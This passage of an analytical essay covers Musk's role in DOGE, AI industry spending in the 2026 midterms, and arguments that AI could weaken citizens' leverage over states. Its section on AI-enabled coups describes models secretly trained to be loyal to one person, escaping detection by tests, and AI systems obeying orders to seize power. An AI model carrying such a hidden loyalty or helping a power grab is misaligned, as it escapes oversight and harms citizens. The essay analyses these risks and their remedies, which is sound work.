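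In February, Anthropic's best protection was its other customers, because a company can survive losing one buyer if it can still sell to everyone else. Those customers were of little help in June, when the export order stopped Anthropic from selling its best models to anyone. Investors could have covered its losses for a while, but they would have been less willing if they expected the Commerce Department to withdraw each new model, because a developer that can't release its best work soon falls behind those that can.

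## Technology owners inside the US government and in its elections

Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration tested whether a company can refuse the government. Keeping economic and political power separate also requires officials to be able to turn down company owners. Since 2024, some technology owners have become very large campaign donors, and others have taken government posts. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, Tesla and the AI developer xAI, has done both on the largest scale.

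### Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*). On his first day in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office meant to cut spending and staff, and put Musk in charge of it. Musk became a "special government employee", a temporary status that lets people work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs.

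DOGE staff helped close most of USAID, the foreign aid agency. They cancelled thousands of grants and contracts and gained access to payment, personnel and Social Security records. In court, the administration described Musk as an adviser with no power to make decisions. But DOGE staff reportedly told reluctant employees of the aviation regulator that they would be reported to Musk.

Many of these agencies regulated Musk's companies or bought from them. The New York Times (2025) counted 100 contracts between his companies and 17 agencies. *Calculating Risk* (2025), a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that on inauguration day his companies faced at least 65 actual or possible actions by 11 agencies. It estimates that 40 of these could cost the companies $2.37 billion in total, half of it over allegedly misleading statements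 about Tesla's driver-assistance software.

The staff called their estimate conservative, but they added up possible penalties without judging whether the government would have won its cases. Musk was then worth more than $400 billion, so even the full amount would have cost him less than 0.6% of his fortune. He probably had more to gain from faster rocket licences or looser rules for driverless cars, which the staff did not count.

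By the time Musk left, many of the cases had stalled or ended, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The Justice Department dropped a case that accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees. A discrimination inquiry at Tesla ended when Trump revoked the order behind it, though the revocation applied to every federal contractor. The securities regulator's lawsuit against Musk was still ongoing when he left.

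SpaceX's new contracts are also hard to interpret. beSpacific's *Cut to Shreds* summarises a watchdog's finding that SpaceX won $6.3 billion in deals while Musk served in the government. Most of that was probably an April 2025 award of $5.9 billion for military launches. The competition for those launches had begun under President Biden, and two rivals also won large shares of the work.

Trump had his own reasons for weakening regulators. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that populist politicians and large technology companies both dislike agencies and courts that slow them down. An owner can therefore benefit from a weaker agency without having asked for one.

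### What courts and inspectors found

Courts slowed DOGE but mostly did not stop it. According to Nextgov/FCW (2026), a judge limited its access to sensitive Treasury systems in February 2025 but later allowed some access. In March another judge found that Musk had probably used powers that require Senate confirmation when DOGE shut down USAID, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order ten days later. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. These orders were all temporary, so they did not settle whether DOGE had acted lawfully.

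*Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that one DOGE employee had access to three federal payment systems in early 2025. The Treasury did not fully follow its own security rules when it granted that access, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* (2026). An employee also sent personal information to two DOGE members at another agency without approval. FedScoop reports that Treasury officials considered the risk low because the file contained no Social Security numbers or addresses.

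Other inquiries were still open in spring 2026. The Social Security Administration's inspector general was reviewing a complaint that a former DOGE employee had misused the agency's data, according to *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026). The National Labor Relations Board's inspector general was investigating a whistleblower's claim that DOGE had secretly removed large amounts of data from the agency, which had cases against SpaceX and Tesla.

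None of these findings shows that government data reached Musk's companies. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer raises the possibility that xAI is using such data to develop its models, but he gives no evidence. The agencies' inspectors general are best placed to find out, but Trump fired 19 of them within days of taking office. Two of their offices had open inquiries involving Musk's companies. A judge later ruled that eight of the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

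### Conflicts of interest and the need for expertise

A criminal law bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances. It covers advice as well as decisions, so being only an adviser would not exempt Musk. But it applies to fairly specific matters, such as a contract, an investigation or a rule for one industry. A plan to cut staff across the government would probably fall outside it, even if one of the agencies was investigating the adviser's company.

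The White House let Musk decide when he had a conflict of interest. A week after Trump's press secretary explained this arrangement, Trump fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics. Only the Justice Department could have prosecuted Musk for breaking conflict-of-interest law, and it answers to the president, so in practice enforcement depended on Trump's willingness.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went through a more formal process. He and his firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, and he gave up shares in several large technology companies. White House lawyers granted him two waivers in 2025, which the law allows when an official's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect his work. That November, The New York Times counted at least 449 AI-related investments that he still held, directly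 or through his firm. Sacks said he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money. The count probably overstates the conflict, since many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies. But the waivers did not disclose what his remaining holdings were worth, so outsiders could not check whether they were small enough to qualify.

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They skipped the usual training and were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. Days later OpenAI won the first of the Defense Department's four $200 million AI agreements. The commissions probably did not decide the award, because the Army said the officers would not work on matters involving their own companies, and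 three other developers received the remaining agreements within a month. But an executive who advises the Army will still learn what it wants to buy next.

Supporters of these appointments say the government needs people who know how to train an AI model or land a rocket, and that it can't match what companies pay them. Such appointments go back at least to the Second World War, when William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, helped run American arms production and became a three-star general.

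The need for expertise is a good reason to hire executives but a weaker reason to let them keep their business interests. Knudsen resigned from General Motors, and Henry Paulson sold almost $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares when he became Treasury secretary in 2006. The law lets officials defer the tax on such sales. A founder can't easily sell a controlling stake, so someone like Musk would need a much narrower job, away from the agencies that regulate or pay his companies.

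### The quarrel of June 2025

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and began attacking Trump's tax and spending bill, which would raise the deficit and end tax credits for electric cars. On 5 June Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but he took this back the same evening. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, reducing the company's value by about $150 billion.

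Neither man carried out his threat. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them. The same month, xAI got an agreement with the Defense Department. Musk announced a new political party but did little to build it. In November Trump again nominated Jared Isaacman, an associate of Musk's, to run NASA. He had withdrawn the first nomination just before the quarrel.

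Musk spent $290 million and ran DOGE, but he had not captured the government. Congress passed the bill he opposed, Trump signed it and the tax credits ended. Trump could also do without him as an adviser. In spaceflight, however, the government and SpaceX depended on each other. The government had no other way to do much of what SpaceX did, and SpaceX would have lost billions of dollars in revenue without government contracts. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, urged the president to seize the company. Russia's government could take Khodorkovsky's oil wells and have another company run them, but running SpaceX's rockets without the cooperation of its managers and engineers would have been much harder.

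The dependence protected the contracts during the two men's public quarrel. But both could still refuse each other on matters unrelated to space, so economic and political power had merged in at most one industry.

### SpaceX and xAI in late 2026

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later sold shares to the public. A single company now launches military satellites, runs the Starlink internet service, owns the social network X and develops the Grok AI models. Officials who have a dispute with one part of the company have to consider what they need from its other businesses.

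The government still depends on SpaceX. The company has won at least $10 billion in new contracts since Musk left DOGE, including $4.2 billion for a system to track targets from space, according to a left-leaning group's figures cited in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026). SpaceX also made about 94% of American orbital launches in 2025 and roughly 90% in 2026, though these percentages exaggerate the government's dependence because they include launches of SpaceX's own Starlink satellites. Even so, Novelly reports that the government will probably have no replacement for SpaceX on its most important missions for years.

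The government may depend on SpaceX more than SpaceX depends on it. Musk said in November that government contracts would make up less than 5% of SpaceX's revenue within a year, and offered to cancel any that the government did not want. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and SpaceX would still need the government for launch licences and radio frequencies. Investors seem to think Washington can hurt him. *Elon Musk's empire braces for Democratic crackdown* (Basu, 2026) reports that after Democrats won control of Congress that month, Tesla and SpaceX lost about $460 billion in market value in two days before rebounding.

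SpaceX has already used its bargaining power to seek a higher price for Starlink, arguing during the Iran war in 2026 that the Pentagon should pay more (Jeans, 2026, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*). Its control over the service matters more. In 2022, Musk refused to extend Starlink to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. In October 2026, a slowdown of Starshield, the government version of Starlink, disrupted Ukraine's drone operations, and members of Congress want to know what part Musk played.

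SpaceX runs its network continuously, so a decision by its owner can affect a battle the same day, whereas Anthropic could not switch off Claude after delivering it. SpaceX is also harder to replace than Anthropic. Amazon's competing satellite service is still a year or two from being operational, according to an industry group's president quoted by Novelly.

Musk has also returned to government. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth named him a leader of Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. He shares the job with former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. They have 120 days to finish the study, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Project Meridian*. Musk and Luckey are therefore advising the Pentagon on how it will fight while owning companies that could supply the equipment.

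Democrats plan to investigate SpaceX's contracts and DOGE when they take control of Congress in January. Trump has said he would protect Musk (Berkowitz, *Trump vows to protect Musk, floats pre-emptive staff pardons*, 2026), and Musk has warned that he will "come for" whoever is behind such attacks (quoted in Political Wire, *Elon Musk Will Fight Back if Democrats Investigate*, 2026). Hearings could reveal how the military became so dependent on SpaceX, but the government would gain more freedom by paying for alternatives. In November the Pentagon conditionally committed to lend $150 million to Rocket Lab, a smaller launch company.

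### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI industry's election money in 2026 went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national law that overrides the states' AI rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

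A rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. This condition may limit the network less than it seems, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns.

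AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. They were modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The table compares their two most prominent contests with contests in which the cryptocurrency industry and Musk spent heavily.

| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1m against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
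| Same primary | Public First: about $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Ohio, Senate | Crypto industry: $64m against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| Texas, Senate | Musk: $160m for Ken Paxton | Paxton lost |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about two-fifths of it on his race, by Sledge's count. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

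After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sledge's interviewees thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

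Spending on safe seats can make a group look more powerful than it is. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Musk was the largest individual donor of the midterms, spending at least $475 million. Basu cites a WIRED analysis that found more than 99% of the traceable money went to losing candidates. After winning in Texas, the Democrat James Talarico praised Musk as a "great business leader" and offered to work with him. This fits Lindblom's argument, since Musk's side had lost the election but he still employed thousands of Texans.

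### What campaign money can buy

Research suggests that money often has little effect on general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaigns' calls, visits and mail. Their best estimate was that these persuaded nobody in a general election, where most people vote for their usual party. They sometimes worked in primaries and ballot measures, so it made sense for the AI groups to concentrate on primaries. Musk's $290 million in 2024 may have helped Trump, but Trump won partly because voters were unhappy about prices, and his opponent's side spent more. No one can check Musk's claim that Trump would have lost without him.

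It is also hard to show that donations change votes in Congress. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that in roughly three-quarters of cases, donations either had no clear effect on legislators' votes or had the opposite of the expected effect. But those studies mostly covered direct donations, which the law limits to a few thousand dollars each. Super PACs appeared only in 2010, and a lawmaker may react differently to a group that can spend $8 million against him.

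There is better evidence that money buys access. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, members of Congress and senior staff were at least three times as likely to take part. Access probably matters most on technical issues that few voters follow, and AI policy was such an issue until recently.

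Some lawmakers also drop a bill because they fear an expensive campaign against them, and election results don't show this. White argues that much of the crypto industry's influence in Congress came from such fear, and that the industry's losses in 2026 have weakened it. The Bores race could increase or reduce that fear among state legislators considering AI laws. They have seen opponents of such laws spend $8 million against Bores, who wrote one, and supporters spend almost twice as much to defend him.

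### Do rival AI companies check each other?

By Friedman's reasoning, Public First is useful because a candidate opposed by one group of rich people could turn to another. A politician who opposed the crypto industry had no comparable backers within it. The rivalry between AI companies also gives each side a reason to expose the other's weak arguments and hidden spending.

But the main donors on both sides have a financial interest in AI developers, and they disagree about a fairly narrow range of policies. Neither network campaigned for Senator Sanders's plan to take half the companies' shares or for a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulations that would suit it. The concern is reasonable, because large developers can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a start-up, but it fits the actual laws less well. The California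 law that Anthropic supported in 2025 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not most start-ups.

Voters and candidates still expressed other views in the 2026 elections, despite the companies' money. Voters rejected data centres in 44 of 45 local referendums, according to Basu, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". Voters cared more about electricity, land and jobs than about the safety rules that divided the two networks.

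The companies may have more influence when Congress writes the details of a law, because few voters follow that work and lawmakers need technical advice. Democrats are preparing a bill that would require independent testing of advanced models and make developers liable for harmful outputs. If the companies' rivalry protects the public, it should help lawmakers spot loopholes that would benefit one developer. It will help less with provisions that all the developers dislike, so lawmakers will need advice on those from people the companies don't pay.

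## How AI could change the dependence of states on companies and citizens

Elections are one reason governments take account of citizens. Another is that rulers have needed people to pay taxes, work, fight and staff the government, and people could refuse. If AI supplied most of this revenue and labor, rulers would depend less on citizens and more on whoever owns or controls the AI. Several recent works argue that this would weaken democracy, and research on oil-rich states offers a partial test of that argument.

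### What rulers have needed from people

Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. Its members made him give up several of his powers. The sociologist Charles Tilly saw bargains of this kind as a main source of representative government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies his reasoning to AI. If a few AI companies earn most of a country's income, the government can fund itself by taxing them and has less need to bargain with everyone else.

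Workers can also put pressure on a state by refusing to work. In 1980 strikes spread from Poland's shipyards to hundreds of workplaces, and the communist government had to accept an independent trade union. It could have waited the strikers out if machines had been doing their jobs. AI will probably weaken the bargaining power of office workers before that of dockers or electricians, because robots lag behind software. Kulveit and colleagues add that states built schools partly because they needed skilled workers. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, found that many governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. Governments would still have that motive after automation.

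Soldiers are the hardest people for a ruler to do without. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An autonomous weapon would not refuse such an order unless someone designed it to. Evidence from China on facial recognition suggests that surveillance can also help police stop a protest before soldiers have to decide whether to obey.

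Officials sometimes refuse orders as well. In 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official obeyed, but the departures alarmed the public and Congress. If an AI system had carried out the order, there would have been no departures to alert them. But developers could train such systems to refuse unlawful orders more consistently than people do, so a lot depends on who writes the systems' instructions.

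AI mostly shifts the power to refuse the state, rather than eliminating it, from millions of workers, soldiers and officials to the few companies that build and run the models. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026, but the Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI within hours.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies and states serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and neither can function without human work and thought. AI would remove the need for human work and thought, which would also weaken people's ability to steer. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling, because a company that insists on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a government that does so would fall behind other governments.

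Economic and political influence then reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against rules that would slow them down. They can also influence public opinion, since most of the largest social networks belong to companies that invest heavily in frontier AI. This is Zingales's vicious circle, except that the workers and customers who used to restrain companies also lose economic power.

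According to the paper, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would prevent poverty but may create a new kind of dependence. People who used to fund the government would live on its payments, so the government would have leverage over them instead of the other way round. In a mild example of this, Alaska's governor used a veto to halve residents' oil dividend in 2016.

The weakest step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the one from losing economic weight to losing political control. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and rarely go on strike, but politicians in rich democracies court them more than almost anyone, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on younger people's work, and that no democracy has ever had an electorate made up almost entirely of dependants. They accept that the value of states' dependence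 on people's work is hard to judge, because nobody has seen a society without it. That makes their argument hard to refute and also hard to confirm in time to act on it.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people either because people bring in revenue or because people can threaten their hold on power. AI that can do almost any job removes the first motive. For example, the state no longer gains future tax revenue by educating children, so it has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

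In this account, companies affect the state through the taxes they pay. AI developers collect a fee from every business that uses their models instead of employees, and the state taxes the developers. The state then has a strong interest in the developers' success and a weak one in its citizens' productivity. Drago and Laine call this an "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many economists and political scientists see in countries rich in oil or minerals.

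Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign that anyone can check. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. They say the curse is taking hold if other countries' accounts start to look like those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies 75%. But Norway is a thriving democracy, so the percentage alone is not enough to tell whether a country is in trouble. Drago and Laine credit Norway's success to the strong institutions it had before it found oil.

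The argument also assumes that governments will be able to collect the AI income, which is doubtful. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a moderate wave of automation in the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than profits. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but government deficits rise by almost 1% of GDP if public services keep up with demand. Governments could avoid the larger deficits by expanding public services by 7.3% instead of 11.3%.

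The result is worse if foreign investors supply the new machines, because much of the income then leaves the country. Deficits can then rise even if the government doesn't expand public services. A European country whose businesses rent their AI from American companies could therefore lose taxes on wages without gaining much from AI. It would be short of money and would still need its remaining taxpayers, which is nearly the opposite of an oil state's position. We can learn little from the model about the near-total replacement of workers that Drago and Laine have in mind, but it suggests that governments would have to change their tax systems before they could fund themselves from AI.

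### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power by force have always needed helpers, who can refuse or reveal the plan. The researchers think AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the government and armed forces could then adopt it. A small group could also keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

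A company executive could gain control of the state most directly by making the army's AI software secretly loyal to him, because he then wouldn't need to lobby anybody. He wouldn't need to control all of the army's software, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside. A president could also combine state and corporate power by taking over an AI developer, which would be easier if AI were developed in a single national project.

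A company coup could work, however, only if the armed forces had given AI control over weapons without good safeguards, everyone's tests had failed to detect the hidden loyalty, and the developer's staff either did not notice or kept quiet. The need for these conditions is the weakest part of the argument today. The argument may become stronger as AI takes over more of the developers' own research, because fewer employees will then see how a model was made.

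The remedies for AI-assisted seizures of power are fairly concrete. Outside experts can search models for hidden loyalties, armies can buy AI from several developers, and developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

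### What oil did to democracy

Researchers can test one part of these arguments, the comparison with oil. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A statistical summary of 29 studies found that oil was bad for democracy, and a separate study using better data on government revenue found that oil had a large effect on how long autocracies last. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy support, though *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2018) says that researchers still disagree about how oil causes this harm.

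Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate their oil income. So they used records going back to 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as it earned more from oil, and found no evidence that this happened.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, non-producers were five times as likely to become democratic. They think the change came from the nationalisations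 of the 1970s. Until then, seven Western companies had kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Afterwards, those countries' governments kept most of them.

Political scientists still dispute this. Some think the pattern comes from particular events in the Middle East and North Africa, where many of the richest oil autocracies are, rather than from a worldwide rule.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little to keep autocrats in power when private companies took most of the profit, so the greater danger from AI may come when governments own the AI companies or tax them heavily. The evidence is also much stronger for autocracies than for democracies, where Ross found mixed results. It better supports the prediction that AI income would help the rulers of Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia stay in power than the prediction that it would turn France into an autocracy.

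Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. *Position* (2026), which argues that governments should tax AI by the token before they lose the incentive to, claims that most citizens of rentier states live in abject poverty, and wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as examples. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a country with similar resource income per person. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Omanis gained health care and schools, but very little say in how the country is run.

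Drago and Laine expect AI income to be worse than oil income, because it won't run out and AI could replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs. But a company can shift its AI profits to a country with lower taxes, which it can't do with an oilfield. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) also raises this problem. Rulers of oil states sell mainly to foreigners, so it hardly matters to them whether their own people have money. AI companies sell to businesses that need customers with money, at least until much of the economy consists of machines supplying other machines.

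### An illustration: a state whose revenue reverses

Suppose a state raises $100 billion a year, with $80 billion from taxes on the wages of 20 million workers and $20 billion from four AI companies of equal size. AI then takes over most of the work, and wages now supply $20 billion and the AI companies $80 billion. The table shows the yearly revenue the state would lose if various people stopped work or left the country. Its last two rows replace the four companies with 400 small ones or a single large one.

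| Who withdraws | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| One worker in ten | $8bn | $2bn |
| One of four AI companies | $5bn | $20bn |
| One of 400 AI companies | $0.05bn | $0.2bn |
| The only AI company | $20bn | $80bn |

Before the change, two million workers could do the state more damage than any of the four companies could. Afterwards, one company can do ten times as much damage as two million workers. The companies' owners have gained most of the bargaining power the workers lost.

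With 400 companies, the workers lose just as much, but no single owner gains much. The government can refuse any one of them, and they can still fund different candidates, as Friedman hoped, unless they act together or all need the same licence. With one company, neither it nor the government could survive a break, so the two are in effect fused.

If the state owns the company, nobody outside the government can withhold the $80 billion. Ministers appoint the managers and collect the profits, and workers and private owners have both lost their leverage. This case most resembles the oil states after the 1970s. Voters can still remove the ministers, but elections must then restrain the government without the pressure that taxes, strikes and private wealth used to add. Senator Sanders's plan to take half the shares of the big AI companies would fall between this case and private ownership.

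The table exaggerates the power of a company that has good competitors. If the other three could take over three-quarters of a departing company's business, the state would lose $5 billion instead of $20 billion. A government can also stop an owner from removing the data centres, although it may not be able to run them without the staff.

### Could companies come to need the state less?

AI developers rely on courts to enforce their contracts, on police to protect their buildings and on officials to approve power lines and chip exports. A company with much more capable AI might provide its own security and electricity, and could make countries compete to host it. Drago and Laine expect the leading developers to gain economic power that only states have had. Government agencies might become unable to work without such a company's models, much as the Pentagon already partly depends on SpaceX.

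The East India Company had more political power than any modern business. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India, collected taxes there and had an army about twice the size of Britain's. But it had needed a government loan in 1773, Parliament had to renew its charter every twenty years, and its directors lived in London, within reach of the law. Parliament gradually tightened its control, but the Crown took over the company's territories only in 1858, 85 years after the loan. Few of the people the company governed had any say in this.

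A company's lead may not last long. Drago and Laine fear that people who are rich when AI replaces workers will stay at the top permanently. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to industrialists during it.

### Reasons for doubt

All these arguments depend on AI replacing most human work, which may take a long time. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, even as electricity and computers spread. Many optimists expect AI to create new jobs as earlier machines did, a view summarised in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow the replacement of workers, which would give voters time to change the tax system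 while they still have leverage.

However, healthy wages in the meantime wouldn't settle the question. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Change could also come too fast for democratic politics. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI will probably compress a century of technical progress into less than a decade. A parliament elected every four years would then face at least forty years' worth of new technology between elections.

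Competition may keep AI companies from becoming profitable enough for a state to rely on them for most of its revenue. If several developers sell similar models, they have to cut their prices, and most of the benefit goes to the businesses and consumers who use them. The state would then depend on many taxpayers instead of a few. But the profits might go to the owners of something scarcer, such as chips, land or electricity, who could be just as few.

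Open-weight models also weaken dominant companies, because a company can't withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. But users still need computers to run it, and the best open models trail the leading closed ones. Open weights don't improve workers' bargaining power, since a free model can replace them as easily as an expensive one.

Finally, states still have the police and the army. Russia broke Yukos, China stopped Ant's share offering, and the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market. A state that acts in time can probably bring an AI company under its control more easily than the company can capture the state. That should ease fears of rule by technology billionaires, but not fears of the government itself. A government that no longer needs human soldiers can use force against its citizens without persuading any of them to take part. Laws that keep people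 in charge of weapons and policing may therefore protect citizens' bargaining power more than a tax on AI would.
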